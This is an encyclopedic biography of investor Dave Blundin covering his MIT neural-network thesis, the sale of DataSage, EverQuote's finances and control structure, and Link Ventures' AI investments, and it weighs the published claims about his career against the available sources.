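# Dave Blundin: founder, venture investor, MIT instructor and Moonshots co-host

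## From MIT's AI laboratory to the sale of DataSage, 1980s to 2002

Dave (David) Blundin is an American software founder and venture investor. In the 1980s he studied neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numbers called weights, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He sold the data-mining company DataSage in 2000. Data mining means searching large sets of records for patterns that predict something, such as what a customer will buy. He later founded Link Ventures, a venture capital firm, which invests in young private companies in return for shares. He also co-founded the insurance marketplace EverQuote and the venture studio Cogo Labs, and became a co-host of the technology podcast Moonshots. A venture studio, or incubator, starts or houses new companies and supplies them with staff, data and technology.

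Most published biographies of Blundin come from companies he founded or chairs. They can be checked against company filings, MIT records and press reports from the time. These sources are fairly plentiful for the sale of DataSage but thin for the years between university and 1997, and some of the largest claims about his career concern those years.

Blundin earned a bachelor's degree (SB) in electrical engineering and computer science in 1988, according to MIT News' *Tech Review lists young innovators* (November 1999). His biography on EverQuote's *Board of Directors* page lists the subject as computer science and gives the title of his thesis at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, "Neural Network Simulations on a Connection Machine".

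### Neural networks on the Connection Machine

Daniel Hillis designed the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of very simple processors, as a doctoral student at MIT. In *The Connection Machine*, Hillis (1985) argued that ordinary computers keep the processor and memory apart, so a large machine spends most of its time moving data between them. He estimated that the processor was always busy but took up only two or three percent of the silicon, while the rest sat idle, and adding memory made this imbalance worse.

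Hillis proposed to merge the two parts and build a machine from perhaps a million identical cells, each with a little memory and processing power of its own. One example in the thesis uses a picture of a thousand by a thousand points, with one cell for each point. To smooth the picture, every cell averages the values of its four neighbours. All the cells do this at the same time, so the machine completes four million additions in the time an ordinary computer needs for four.

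Hillis designed the Connection Machine mainly to retrieve commonsense knowledge from large webs of linked concepts, but it also suited neural networks. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. Units in the same layer do not need one another's results, so a thousand processors can compute a thousand of these sums at once. In 1987, the year before Blundin graduated, Brown described two ways of running neural networks on the machine in *Neural Network Implementation Approaches for the Connection Machine*. In both, the processors worked in parallel to update the weights and to pass signals and errors through the network.

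The Connection Machine did speed up neural network training. Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues reached 40 million weight updates a second on a later model, the CM-2, with about 65,000 processors. Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991), in *CNAPS*, a set of slides about a rival chip, listed 7 million for the Cray 2 supercomputer. A student who simulated neural networks on a Connection Machine in the late 1980s was therefore using some of the best equipment then available for the purpose. The title of Blundin's bachelor's thesis places him in the field more than two decades before neural networks became the dominant method in AI, though it isn't evidence of a discovery.

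### MicroStrategy, Cirrus and Scan-Optics

Biographies differ on what Blundin did next. American Banker's *David Blundin*, an author's note from the DataSage years, calls him a "founding member" of MicroStrategy, which makes software that helps managers query their companies' data, and says he managed projects there for several large customers. The EverQuote biography omits MicroStrategy, although Sanju Bansal, a former MicroStrategy chief operating officer, sits on EverQuote's board with him. It says Blundin ran Cirrus Recognition Systems before 1997 and calls Cirrus "one of the first commercially successful machine-learning companies", but gives no sales figures and names no customers.

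The two accounts are compatible, and the name Cirrus connects them. According to American Banker, Blundin had concluded that conventional neural networks broke down on very large databases with many fields per record. This led to a pattern-recognition algorithm called CirrusNet, the first that DataSage put into its product.

The dates are less certain. Link Ventures dates Blundin's work at Scan-Optics, a Connecticut manufacturer of document scanners, to "as early as 1992". According to an unsourced account, Blundin started Cirrus in 1994 and made its first sale by licensing its character-recognition software to Scan-Optics for $300,000. If both are right, he worked with Scan-Optics for two years before Cirrus existed, perhaps as a contractor or an employee. One of the dates may also be wrong. MicroStrategy probably came first, since it began in 1989, but none of these biographies gives dates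 for Blundin's time there.

Scan-Optics itself did use neural networks. Its *Form 10-K* (1999), the annual report it filed with the US securities regulator, dates the launch of its "In-Line Neural Classifier" to July 1996. This neural network read up to 7,500 handprinted characters a second. Compared with the company's existing software, it halved the share of characters rejected as unreadable and cut the share misread by 10 percent. The description of the classifier names neither an inventor nor an outside supplier.

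### The "godfather of quantization"

Link Ventures claims on its website that Blundin "pioneered quantizing neural networks", ran them on custom hardware at Scan-Optics, and has a reputation as the "godfather of quantization".

Quantization means storing a neural network's numbers with fewer bits, so that the network needs less memory and computation. Suppose all the weights lie between -1 and 1, and the program normally stores each as a 32-bit number. An 8-bit integer can represent the whole numbers from -127 to 127. To store the weight 0.37 as an 8-bit integer, the program multiplies it by 127, gets 46.99 and rounds to 47. To use the weight, it divides 47 by 127 and gets 0.3701. The stored number takes up a quarter of the space and is off by about 0.0001. The error never exceeds 0.004 on this scale, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel because a unit adds up many products.

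Quantization saves time and power as well as storage. Warden (2015) explained in *Why are eight bits enough for deep neural networks* that fetching numbers from a computer's main memory is slow and uses a lot of power, so cutting that traffic by 75 percent is "a very big help". These savings are why quantization is now routine and why a claim to have pioneered it carries weight with investors and students.

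Engineers were building neural hardware around low-precision numbers before 1992. *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*, a 1990 review by Holler, compared nine neural-network chips from companies and universities. Seven stored their weights in six bits or fewer. Six of the nine could not learn on the chip, so users had to work out the weights elsewhere and load them into the coarser hardware, essentially the step that Link credits to Blundin. AT&T Bell Labs designed one of the chips for the same application, handprinted characters. It used weights of one to four bits and let users trade precision for more connections.

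In their slides dated July 1991, Hammerstrom and Tahara go further and argue for the practice. Their company, Adaptive Solutions, sold a chip called CNAPS that could store weights in 1, 8 or 16 bits. Citing earlier studies, they say such limited precision is sufficient for neural-network algorithms. According to the slides, one chip held 128,000 weights at 16 bits or 256,000 at 8 bits, and it ran twice as fast with 8-bit weights.

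According to an undated Tech Monitor report, Scan-Optics agreed to build a CNAPS board with 512 processors into its character-recognition systems, in a deal worth up to $2.5 million over two years. This may be the "custom inference-time hardware" in Link's biography (inference is the running of a network that has already been trained). If so, support for 8-bit weights came with the chip, and Blundin's contribution would have been the engineering needed to make a recognition network work well within that limit, not the invention of the method. The connection is a guess, because the report does not mention Blundin.

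A patent or dated technical report in Blundin's name would show what he built and when, but it would not establish priority for the general idea, because the chips in Holler's review are older. In early 1999 Scan-Optics held nine US patents on mechanical systems, circuits and software algorithms, with expiry dates from 2003 to 2018. A patent from the early 1990s would expire within that range, but the filing lists neither titles nor inventors.

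The narrower claim that Blundin was an early practitioner could well be true. When Holler wrote, none of the nine chips had yet been proven in a real application, so anyone who had a low-precision network reading forms in customers' mailrooms in 1992 was early. But the filing's product history lists no neural product that year. It lists a new scanner, the Series 9000, in June 1992, and the neural classifier for that scanner only four years later. Such histories are selective, and this one could easily omit a prototype or a custom job for one customer. Still, the evidence supports nothing stronger than "early practitioner". The word "godfather" is Link's own, and Link quotes no outside engineer in support. The podcast notes to VentureFizz's *Episode 374*, an interview with Blundin, repeat the 1992 claim in nearly the same words, so they add no independent support.

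### DataSage

Blundin founded DataSage in 1997 in Reading, a suburb of Boston, and ran it as chief executive. Its customers were mainly retailers, and its software searched their records for patterns in what shoppers looked at and bought. A retailer could use the results to change what each visitor saw on its website, or to choose who should get which e-mail or catalogue. In 2000 KDnuggets, a newsletter on data mining, reported that the software could also estimate the profit from each group of shoppers, or from individual shoppers. The newsletter listed Amazon.com, Drugstore.com, Outpost.com and Sears Roebuck among DataSage's customers.

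Later accounts emphasize Amazon, and one chapter of the VentureFizz interview is titled "Meeting Jeff Bezos & Building Personalization at Amazon". Press reports from 2000 confirm that Amazon was a customer but do not establish how much of its personalization ran on DataSage's software. Amazon also had its own engineers working on personalization.

In 1999 *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, put Blundin, then 32, on its list of 100 young innovators. Innovators Under 35's *David Blundin* (1999) argued that the web was producing more information than businesses could make sense of, that data mining might become one of the most important economic fields of the next century, and that Blundin was "likely to be a key innovator" in it. The profile quoted only one person, the venture capitalist Duncan McCallum of One Liberty Ventures, who called Blundin "the most visionary person I have ever met"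 in decision-support software. It did not state whether One Liberty had a stake in DataSage. The award is good evidence of Blundin's standing in 1999, but it was based on expectations for a two-year-old company, and the profile does not mention quantization or Scan-Optics.

### The sale to Vignette

On January 10, 2000, Vignette, a company in Austin, Texas, that sold software for managing websites, agreed to buy DataSage. It was Vignette's largest acquisition at the time. DataSage had about 100 employees, compared with 800 at Vignette. Vignette paid with about 3.16 million shares of its own stock.

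Press reports valued those shares at between about $554 million and $606 million. The lowest figure, $553.6 million, comes from a Bloomberg report that the Deseret News carried. Vignette's shares stood at $183.31 that morning, up $8.13, so they had closed at about $175.19 on the previous trading day. At that closing price, 3.16 million shares were worth $553.6 million. InternetNews' *Vignette Acquires DataSage* (2000) put the deal at $577 million, or about $182.60 a share, which fits a price from the day of the announcement.

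The highest figure, $606.4 million, appeared in a *Wall Street Journal* headline the next day. It implies a price of almost $192 a share if the deal consisted only of the 3.16 million shares. But Vignette also took over DataSage's stock options and set aside some 250,000 shares for key employees. With those included, the implied price drops to about $178, close to the market price before the news. Either a later share price or a wider count of shares could explain why this figure is higher than the others. The number of shares is the firmest fact about the deal, because every dollar value depends on which day's share price is used.

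The description of DataSage as a "unicorn", the term that the investor Aileen Lee coined in 2013 for a private start-up worth at least $1 billion, relies on the same choice. The calculation uses Vignette's average share price over the 15 trading days after the deal closed in February 2000, when the stock was higher than in January, and then converts the result into 2015 dollars. Both steps are needed to reach $1 billion. US consumer prices rose by about 38 percent between 2000 and 2015, which would turn $553.6 million into roughly $764 million and $606.4 million into roughly $837 million. People normally apply the term to a company's value at the time, without adjusting for inflation, and by that standard none of the prices reported in January 2000 was close to $1 billion.

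VentureFizz's claim that Vignette bought DataSage for "over $1B in today's dollars" is more defensible. Prices rose about 82 percent between 2000 and 2024, enough to lift even the lowest figure just past $1 billion.

Vignette's shares fell in value. The company lost $532 million in 2000, up from $42.4 million the year before, and laid off staff, according to *Vignette posts year end 532 mil loss effect on downtown project uncertain* (2001), on the property-news site GlobeSt. In early 2001, the stock market valued Vignette at five times its annual revenue and three similar companies at 12 to 33 times theirs, according to InternetNews' *Vignette Warning Has Other Victims*.

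In 2003 Vignette bought another software company, Intraspect, partly in stock. CMSWire's *Vignette to Acquire Collaboration Leader Intraspect* valued the 4.2 million Vignette shares in the deal at about $10 million, or roughly $2.40 each. Adjusted for a three-for-one split in April 2000, the January 2000 price of $175 was about $58, so the stock had fallen about 96 percent. When the Canadian company Open Text bought Vignette in 2009, it paid $321 million, well below the announced price of DataSage alone. How much DataSage's shareholders, including Blundin, made from the sale depended on how soon they sold their Vignette stock, which the reports of the deal do not show.

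Blundin moved to Vignette with the acquisition and, according to EverQuote's biography, served as its chief technologist until 2002. According to the same biography, Blundin became chief executive of Vestmark, a maker of software for managing investment portfolios, in 2001, so the two jobs overlapped.

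## Building companies through Link Ventures and Cogo Labs, 2001 to 2022

### Vestmark

Vestmark began in 2001, and Blundin was its chief executive until 2008. It sells software that banks, brokers and other wealth managers use to run their clients' portfolios. One of the software's main functions is rebalancing. Suppose a client wants a 60:40 split and puts $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. If the shares gain 20 percent, they make up $72,000 of $112,000, or about 64 percent. To restore the split, the software has to sell $4,800 of shares and buy bonds. A large firm has to do this for many clients, each with a different target, and a sale at a profit can trigger a tax bill.

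By 2026 more than 72,000 financial advisers used Vestmark's software for over five million client accounts, which held more than $2 trillion. Vestmark itself managed only about $50 billion, through its advisory arm.

In September 2026 Envestnet, a larger company in the same business, agreed to buy Vestmark. Vestmark (2026) did not disclose the price. Envestnet (2026) announced on December 1 that it had completed the purchase. Cohen (2026) reported in *Vestmark CFO Ferguson, people chief Thurlow exit after Envestnet deal* that a spokesperson had confirmed it was Envestnet's largest acquisition, ahead of its roughly $590 million purchase of Yodlee in 2015, so the price was probably above $590 million.

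Blundin was still Vestmark's chairman in April 2026, according to EverQuote's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), a proxy statement that gives shareholders details of the company's directors before a vote. The sale may have ended his chairmanship, since buyers usually replace an acquired company's board. Cohen's report on the executives who left does not mention him.

### CourseAdvisor, Link Ventures and Autotegrity

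While running Vestmark, Blundin also helped to start CourseAdvisor, which used search engine advertising to draw people to an online directory of courses and passed their enquiries to colleges as sales leads. In remarks carried by RTTNews' *Washington Post Company Buys CourseAdvisor*, Donald Graham, who headed the Washington Post Company, credited a group of MIT and University of Massachusetts graduates and faculty with founding CourseAdvisor in 2004. ClickZ's *Washington Post-Owned Digital Ad Firm Branches Out, Changes Name* identified another co-founder, Greg Titus, as its chairman.

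The Washington Post Company (2007) made a small investment in CourseAdvisor in 2006 and bought the company in October 2007 for an undisclosed price. Blundin had been managing partner of Link Ventures since January 2006, so the sale cannot have funded the firm's launch. Like CourseAdvisor, Link's later companies bought online advertising, found out what each visitor wanted, and sold the enquiry to a business that needed customers.

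Link founded Autotegrity in 2007 to do the same for cars. The company used statistical models to find likely car buyers and matched them with dealers. ADP, a large payroll and business-services company, bought it from Link Ventures and Cogo Labs. According to the announcement in Digital Dealer's *ADP Digital Marketing Building Cambridge Analytics Center* (2012), Autotegrity had doubled its revenue and profit in each of the previous three years. The announcement included no dollar figures or purchase price.

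In January 2016 Blundin became managing partner of a second venture capital firm, Vestigo Ventures, which he co-founded.

### Cogo Labs

The most reliable founding date for Cogo Labs, the venture studio, is June 2005, given in EverQuote's proxy statement. It is the most precise date, comes from a securities filing, and matches the year in Mass Investor Database's *Cogo Labs*, which adds that the company was originally named Adverplex. Link Ventures' *John McGeachie*, a staff biography on the firm's website, gives 2006, perhaps because Link Ventures dates from January of that year. The jobs site Built In lists 2017, the year Blundin handed over as chief executive.

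The name also varies within the proxy statement. Blundin's biography uses "Link Studio, Inc.", while two other directors' biographies and the disclosure of payments use "Cogo Labs, Inc." These appear to be the same company, because Blundin stepped down as chief executive of Link Studio in February 2017, the month Mira Wilczek became chief executive of Cogo Labs.

Wilczek, an MIT-trained engineer who had founded a security consultancy, led Cogo until November 2019. John McGeachie, who previously worked at the software companies CoreStreet and Evernote, leads it now. EverQuote describes Blundin as a co-founder of the studio without naming his partners, and Link credits only him on its page.

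Hired's *Cogo Labs*, a promotional recruitment page, describes the studio as a team of engineers, analysts and entrepreneurs who turned their own ideas into companies. The team shared one set of tools for online marketing, data mining and business analysis, so a new company did not have to build its own. According to *Dave Blundin*, a biography published by XPRIZE, Cogo also held several collections of data, each measured in petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which entrepreneurs could use to vet an idea quickly.

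An invented example shows why such tests are cheap. Suppose a team wants to build a website that matches renters with landlords:

1. Analysts search the data to see how many people look for apartments online and what it costs to reach them.
2. The team puts up a simple page and buys 2,000 visits at $1 each.
3. If 100 visitors ask a landlord to contact them, each enquiry has cost $20.
4. If landlords will pay $25 for an enquiry, the idea makes money on a small scale, and the studio can form a company around it. If they will pay only $10, the studio has lost $1,000 and some staff time.

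This kind of test works best for businesses whose main difficulty is finding customers online. It is little use to a company that must spend years developing a product before selling anything. Good early results may also worsen as the company grows, because it has to move from the cheapest ads to more expensive ones.

Cogo did launch a company in the rental market. Built In's *Tenizen* describes it as a 2013 start-up that aimed to transform apartment rentals. By 2026 Tenizen was a Link subsidiary that delivered advertisements for EverQuote. The original plan may have fallen short, or Tenizen may have added advertising to its rental business. Another Cogo company, Datalign Advisory, matches people with financial advisers.

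VentureFizz introduced an interview with Wilczek by crediting Cogo with an "80% success rate" over 12 years, which it called unprecedented. The introduction did not define success or list the companies. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If a studio tests 50 ideas, turns ten into companies and sees eight survive, its success rate is 80 percent by company but 16 percent by idea. The method is meant to drop weak ideas early, so a high survival rate among the remaining companies is less surprising than it sounds.

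### EverQuote

EverQuote is the best-documented company to come out of Cogo Labs because it has published its accounts since preparing to go public in 2018. Blundin founded it in 2008 with Seth Birnbaum, who was chief executive when it went public, and Tomas Revesz, its chief technology officer. Birnbaum and Revesz had earlier co-founded the cybersecurity company Digital Guardian. EverQuote was called AdHarmonics until 2014, according to Xconomy's *Online Insurance Marketplace EverQuote Plans IPO* (2018).

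People use EverQuote's website for free to look for car, home or life insurance. They enter details about themselves and what they want to insure, and EverQuote sells the referral to insurers and agents. Its profit depends on the difference between what it pays to attract a visitor and what insurers pay for the referral.

EverQuote's *Form S-1* (2018), its listing prospectus, shows roughly what attracting those visitors cost. EverQuote spent $410 million on advertising in the seven years to April 2018. By then its website had received more than 240 million visits, at about $1.70 of advertising per visit. Those visits had led to more than 35 million quote requests, about one for every seven visits, at about $12 of advertising per request. EverQuote estimated that insurers had sold 4.2 million policies through the site, about one for every eight requests.

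EverQuote grew without much outside money. It said in its prospectus that it had raised less than $10 million in equity to finance the business. Xconomy, citing earlier filings, reported around $37.5 million. The two figures could both be right if investors paid most of the larger sum to existing shareholders for their shares rather than to the company.

EverQuote's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 28, 2018. The offering raised $84 million at $18 a share, above the planned range of $15 to $17, according to Renaissance Capital, which tracks new listings. EverQuote sold about 3.1 million shares and existing shareholders sold about 1.5 million, according to the company's law firm, WilmerHale (2018). That works out to roughly $56 million for EverQuote and $28 million for the existing shareholders, before fees.

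The prospectus and the 2026 proxy statement give these results:

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Net profit or loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 122.8 | -0.9 |
| 2017 | 126.2 | -5.1 |
| 2021 | 418.5 | -19.4 |
| 2022 | 404.1 | -24.4 |
| 2023 | 287.9 | -51.3 |
| 2024 | 500.2 | 32.2 |
| 2025 | 692.5 | 99.3 |

EverQuote's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2023 and then more than doubled in two years. Such swings are a risk because its revenue depends on how much insurers want to spend on finding customers. Relying on a few large customers can add to the risk. Progressive accounted for 23 percent of revenue in 2016, though its share had dropped to 16 percent by early 2018.

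Blundin has chaired EverQuote's board since August 2008 but has not been its chief executive while it has been public. Birnbaum was chief executive when the company listed, and Jayme Mendal has held the job since November 2020. The results are therefore better evidence that Blundin can start and back a company than that he can manage one.

### Control of EverQuote

EverQuote has two classes of shares. A Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. On April 7, 2026, there were 31,769,000 Class A shares and 3,604,278 Class B shares. US securities rules treat Blundin as the holder of 3,157,501 Class A shares and 3,556,462 Class B shares, because he controls the entities that own most of them. His voting power follows from these numbers:

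- Blundin's votes: 3,157,501 + (10 × 3,556,462) = 38,722,121
- All votes: 31,769,000 + (10 × 3,604,278) = 67,811,780
- Blundin's part of the vote: 57.1 percent

He has this majority with 19 percent of the shares. If he sold all his Class A shares, he would still have 52.4 percent of the votes with about 10 percent of the shares. Selling Class B shares would weaken his control much faster, because a Class B share normally turns into a Class A share when its owner transfers it. He would lose his majority after selling about a quarter of his Class B shares.

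Link Ventures owns most of the shares in Blundin's 19 percent, including all the Class B shares, so the figure does not measure his personal wealth. He directly owns only 84,781 Class A shares. He votes Link's shares because he is the managing member of the company that acts as its general partner. In the proxy statement, he disclaims ownership of shares held by the Link entities beyond his financial interest in them.

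Because one holder has more than half the votes, EverQuote is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq does not require such a company to have a majority of independent directors, let independent directors choose the board's nominees, or keep a fully independent compensation committee. EverQuote uses some of these exemptions and has no nominations committee, but it classes five of its seven directors as independent, including all three on the compensation committee. The rules on audit committees still apply in full. Shareholders elect the directors each year, and the nominees with the most votes win, so Blundin can decide who fills every seat.

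EverQuote also buys services from Blundin's other companies. In 2025 it paid Link Ventures and its affiliates about $40.0 million, equal to 5.8 percent of EverQuote's revenue. The affiliates include Cogo Labs, which Blundin owns outright through a holding company, and seven other businesses. They place EverQuote's advertisements on websites and social media and in e-mails. Cogo and other affiliates also provide search-engine marketing and share market research data.

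These payments create a conflict of interest. If EverQuote overpaid Cogo by a dollar, the shares Blundin controls would bear about 19 cents of the loss and other shareholders the rest, while Cogo would gain the full dollar. EverQuote says it believes the terms are at least as favourable as it could get from an unrelated company. Outside shareholders cannot check that claim, because the disclosure gives one total for all the agreements and no prices for particular services.

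The audit committee must review continuing arrangements of this kind every year. One of its three members, John Shields, has been a director of Cogo Labs since 2008 and of Vestmark since 2015. Under EverQuote's policy, a seat on the other company's board does not by itself count as a material interest in a transaction. Wilczek, who sits on the compensation committee, ran Cogo until 2019 and has advised Link since 2020. EverQuote's board considered its directors' relationships and found both Shields and Wilczek independent under Nasdaq's definition. That satisfies the listing rules, but two of the five independent directors have long-standing ties to Blundin's other businesses.

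### The claim of 23 companies

XPRIZE's biography credits Blundin with co-founding 23 companies, at least five of which reached valuations of $100 million or more. EverQuote's proxy statement gives a lower figure of "at least 10" software and internet companies since 2002, in addition to Vestmark. Adding Vestmark and DataSage brings the total to at least 12. The proxy statement names eight businesses that he founded or co-founded, two of which are investment firms.

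| Business | Start | Outcome | Evidence of a value above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSage | 1997 | Sold to Vignette, 2000 | Yes: $554 million to $606 million in Vignette shares |
| Vestmark | 2001 | Sold to Envestnet, 2026 | Yes: Envestnet's largest purchase, ahead of one of about $590 million |
| CourseAdvisor | 2004 | Sold to the Washington Post Company, 2007 | Price undisclosed |
| Cogo Labs | 2005 | Still operating | No valuation found in its public profiles |
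| Link Ventures | 2006 | Still operating | Investment firm |
| Autotegrity | 2007 | Sold to ADP | No price in the announcement |
| EverQuote | 2008 | Listed on Nasdaq, 2018 | Yes: see below |
| Vestigo Ventures | 2016 | Still operating in April 2026 | Investment firm |

EverQuote was worth more than $100 million when it listed. Investors bought $84 million of shares at $18 each, and the Class B shares that Link still holds would have been worth another $64 million at that price. Those two blocks total $148 million, not counting stock held by other shareholders.

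So there is good evidence that three of the companies were worth more than $100 million. CourseAdvisor and Autotegrity could bring the total to five, but confirming this would require their sale prices or an earlier valuation of each.

Cogo's start-ups could account for much of the difference between 12 companies and 23. Whether they belong in the count depends on what "co-founded" means. Built In's *Beyond the Numbers*, for example, describes Datalign's founders turning to Cogo for help conceiving and launching their company. Blundin chaired the studio that helped them, which is a smaller contribution than founding and running a company, as he did with DataSage.

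## Investing in AI and teaching at MIT, 2023 to 2026

### Link's turn to AI

Link Ventures invested in business, consumer internet and security start-ups that used data or AI, according to Blundin's speaker biography for the Davos 2024 programme of the conference series Imagination in Action. The firm's website later described a narrower focus on "technical founders developing disruptive AI technologies", especially those from MIT and Harvard.

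Link Ventures provides pre-seed, seed and Series A capital. Pre-seed money usually supports founders before they have a product, and seed money pays for building the product and finding the first buyers. A Series A is typically the first large round, for a company that already has customers. Link also offers founders desks, housing, payroll, computing power and legal help through its 40,000-square-foot studio in Cambridge. Link says 75 percent of its founding teams have ties to Harvard or MIT.

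The size of Link's funds is harder to establish. Built In puts the firm's "managed capital" at more than $1 billion, which can include the market value of old holdings, such as Link's EverQuote shares, as well as money available for new AI companies. Link's website gives no fund sizes. One staff biography mentions raising money for a fund called Link Ventures 2, and Gilion's *Link Ventures*, a profile in an investor database, names a Link XPV Fund. US private funds normally report the amounts they raise to the securities regulator on a Form D, which would be better evidence than Built In's figure.

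Founder Lodge, a database of start-up funding, lists dates for several rounds in which Link took part. The amounts below are totals from all investors, so Link's share was smaller unless it invested alone.

| Company | Business | Round | Person at Link whom the firm's website credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI | AI models that need little memory | December 2023, $37.6 million | Blundin, for helping the founders |
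| Mercor | Recruitment, including experts for AI developers | January 2024, $3.6 million | Lisa Dolan, for finding and assessing the deal |
| Kintsugi | Software for sales tax | May 2024, $6 million | Lisa Dolan, for finding and assessing the deal |
| Farsight | AI software for financial firms | June 2025, $16 million | Blundin, for persuading the founder to start it |

### Mercor

Lisa Dolan, a managing director at Link, was the lead partner on the Mercor investment. In *The Labor Economy*, Dolan (2025) recounts being introduced to the company at the end of summer 2023 and immediately flying out to meet two of the founders, Brendan Foody and Adarsh Hiremath. They had started Mercor with Surya Midha, a friend from high school. After eight months, the company had revenue of $1 million a year and had taken no outside money.

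Mercor already had paying customers when Dolan found it, so it does not fit the claim on Link's website that the firm has backed companies worth billions "since day one". Dolan also says Mercor was not a case of knowing from the first day.

Mercor's software interviewed applicants, analysed their résumés and looked at their published code. To match people with jobs, it turned descriptions of their skills into lists of numbers called embeddings and compared the lists by cosine similarity. This measure is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For the short lists (4, 3) and (3, 4), the calculation goes as follows:

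- Multiply the matching numbers and add the results: (4 × 3) + (3 × 4) = 24.
- Find the length of each list: √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the same for the other.
- Divide 24 by 5 × 5 to get 0.96.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The method lets a search for one programming skill find people who describe a related skill in different words.

AI developers became important customers of Mercor, which they use to hire people to show a model how to do a task or to judge its answers. For example, a panel of doctors might assess how a model handles a patient's case over several months. According to Dolan, four of the five leading AI laboratories were already customers when Link was considering the investment, and Mercor kept about 35 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs.

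Dolan also writes that Mercor's models choose candidates better than people do. The evidence is Mercor's own test, which treats the preferences of panels of hiring managers as the right answers. A model can score well by agreeing with the panel, whether or not the people it picks are good at the job. Dolan's firm gains if Mercor's reputation rises.

In October 2025 investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in a $350 million funding round, which made each 1 percent of the company worth $100 million on paper. Link has not published the size of its stake, so its gain is unknown, but even a small holding could outweigh the losses from many failed investments of a few million dollars each.

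### Liquid AI, Farsight and Blundin's own choices

Liquid AI grew out of research at MIT on "liquid" neural networks. Unlike units in an ordinary network, each unit in a liquid one has a state that changes continuously, and the input affects how quickly it changes. This helps a small network follow data that vary over time, such as video from a moving drone. The company has since used other designs too, still aiming to run AI on phones and other devices with little memory. In December 2024 the chipmaker AMD led a $250 million round that valued Liquid AI at more than $2 billion.

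Alexander Amini, a co-founder of Liquid AI, credits Link and Blundin with helping the company prepare to raise money and introducing it to customers. His account is good evidence that Blundin worked with the company after Link invested, but it doesn't show who at the firm proposed the deal.

Farsight is a clearer case. Its co-founder Samir Dutta was working on Wall Street and thinking about business school when Blundin suggested that he find two MIT friends and start a company, and promised to write him the check. Blundin therefore first committed to Farsight before it had a product and before the June 2025 round.

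Blitzy uses AI to write software. Its co-founder Brian Elliott credits Boaz Fachler, another Link managing director, with believing in the company early, and thanks Blundin for introductions and publicity. Blundin probably has a say in all of Link's investments as its founder and general partner, but Farsight is the only one of these companies where a founder describes him making the decision. All these testimonials come from Link's website, which is unlikely to include unhappy founders.

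### Exponential Ventures

An earlier version of the people page on Link's website listed Blundin as founder and general partner of Exponential Ventures (XPV) and managing partner of Link. It described XPV's mission as funding "entrepreneurs leveraging aligned AI to positively impact humanity" by addressing the world's grand challenges.

AI researchers usually call a system aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Link does not define the word or describe a test that a start-up must pass. The rest of the sentence concerns social benefit, so "aligned" may mean little more than "used for good purposes". Link also does not say which companies the XPV fund owns, so readers cannot compare the fund's investments with the mission.

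XPV's starting date is also unclear. Superscout, an investor directory, describes it as nearly two decades old and devoted entirely to AI. The age fits Link Ventures, which dates from 2006, but Link's early investments included online marketing. The directory has probably applied Link's age to the newer XPV name.

XPV seems to have been a fund and brand within Link rather than a separate firm. One executive held the title of chief operating officer of "Link-XPV". Link Ventures' *Yianni Psaltis, Ph.D* calls Psaltis a managing director of XPV, while the people page gives the same title at Link. A later version of Link Ventures' biography of Blundin drops XPV. It also raises the number of companies he co-founded from 23 to 24 and changes the date of his claimed work on quantization from 1992 to 1990, without new evidence for either change.

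Psaltis came to the firm from PHD Ventures, where he advised Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation. Blundin sits on XPRIZE's board. Diamandis and Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist and investor who has taught at Harvard and MIT, appear with Blundin on Moonshots and are listed on Link's people page. The page gives no Link job title for either man and does not mention a stake in its funds. They may be advisers, like the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose biography also appears there without a Link title. The page shows that Diamandis and Wissner-Gross are associated with the firm, but not that they choose its investments or share its profits.

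### John Werner and Imagination in Action

John Werner, a managing director and partner at Link, runs the non-profit Ideas in Action. It produces Imagination in Action, a series of events at MIT and in Davos during the World Economic Forum. Werner also founded TEDxBoston and advises both EverQuote and Liquid AI.

The events are useful to Link's companies. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says few venture firms can get their founders speaking slots at Davos, and Kush Bavaria, who left Link to start Ornn, lists Werner's conferences among the firm's benefits. Speaking at one of these events is therefore weak evidence of independent recognition for someone who runs a Link company.

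Werner was previously head of innovation for the MIT Media Lab's Camera Culture group. Ramesh Raskar, who directs that group, also leads the MIT class in which Blundin has taught.

### One class with several names

The *Media Arts and Sciences (MAS)* section of MIT's official catalogue lists two subjects that cover business uses of AI in areas such as health and finance. "AI for Impact: Solving Societal-Scale Problems" (MAS.664) runs in the spring and carries nine units of credit, where a unit stands for about an hour of work a week. "Foundations of AI Ventures" (MAS.665) runs in the fall and carries twelve units. Both subjects end with a summary of a business plan.

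The two courses are in practice one continuing class. Its MIT website lists past terms of both together, under names that include "AI for Impact: Venture Studio", "AI Venture Studio" and "AI Studio". A fall 2024 notice from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems gives "AI for Impact" and "AI Venture Studio" as former names of "Foundations of AI Ventures".

Alex "Sandy" Pentland, an MIT Media Lab professor, created the class about two decades before Blundin joined. Blundin was a mentor in fall 2022, according to *AI and Web3 for Impact*, a Media Lab report on that term's final presentations. The lab's spring 2023 report names him as a co-teacher with Raskar, Werner, the entrepreneur Shahid Azim and Patricia Geli, who worked on health policy.

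Blundin's biographies still call him an MIT instructor, but the official course lists for later terms do not name him. MIT Media Lab's *Fall 2023 Media Arts and Sciences Course List* names Raskar and Pentland. The lists for spring 2024, fall 2024, spring 2025 and spring 2026 name Raskar and two other MIT professors, Pulkit Agrawal and Sertac Karaman. *Fall 2025 Media Arts and Sciences Course List* (Shubart, 2025) adds Werner to those three, so the lists can include someone from Link. MIT Media Lab's *Fall 2026 Media Arts and Sciences Course List* names only Raskar and an instructor called Vyahhi.

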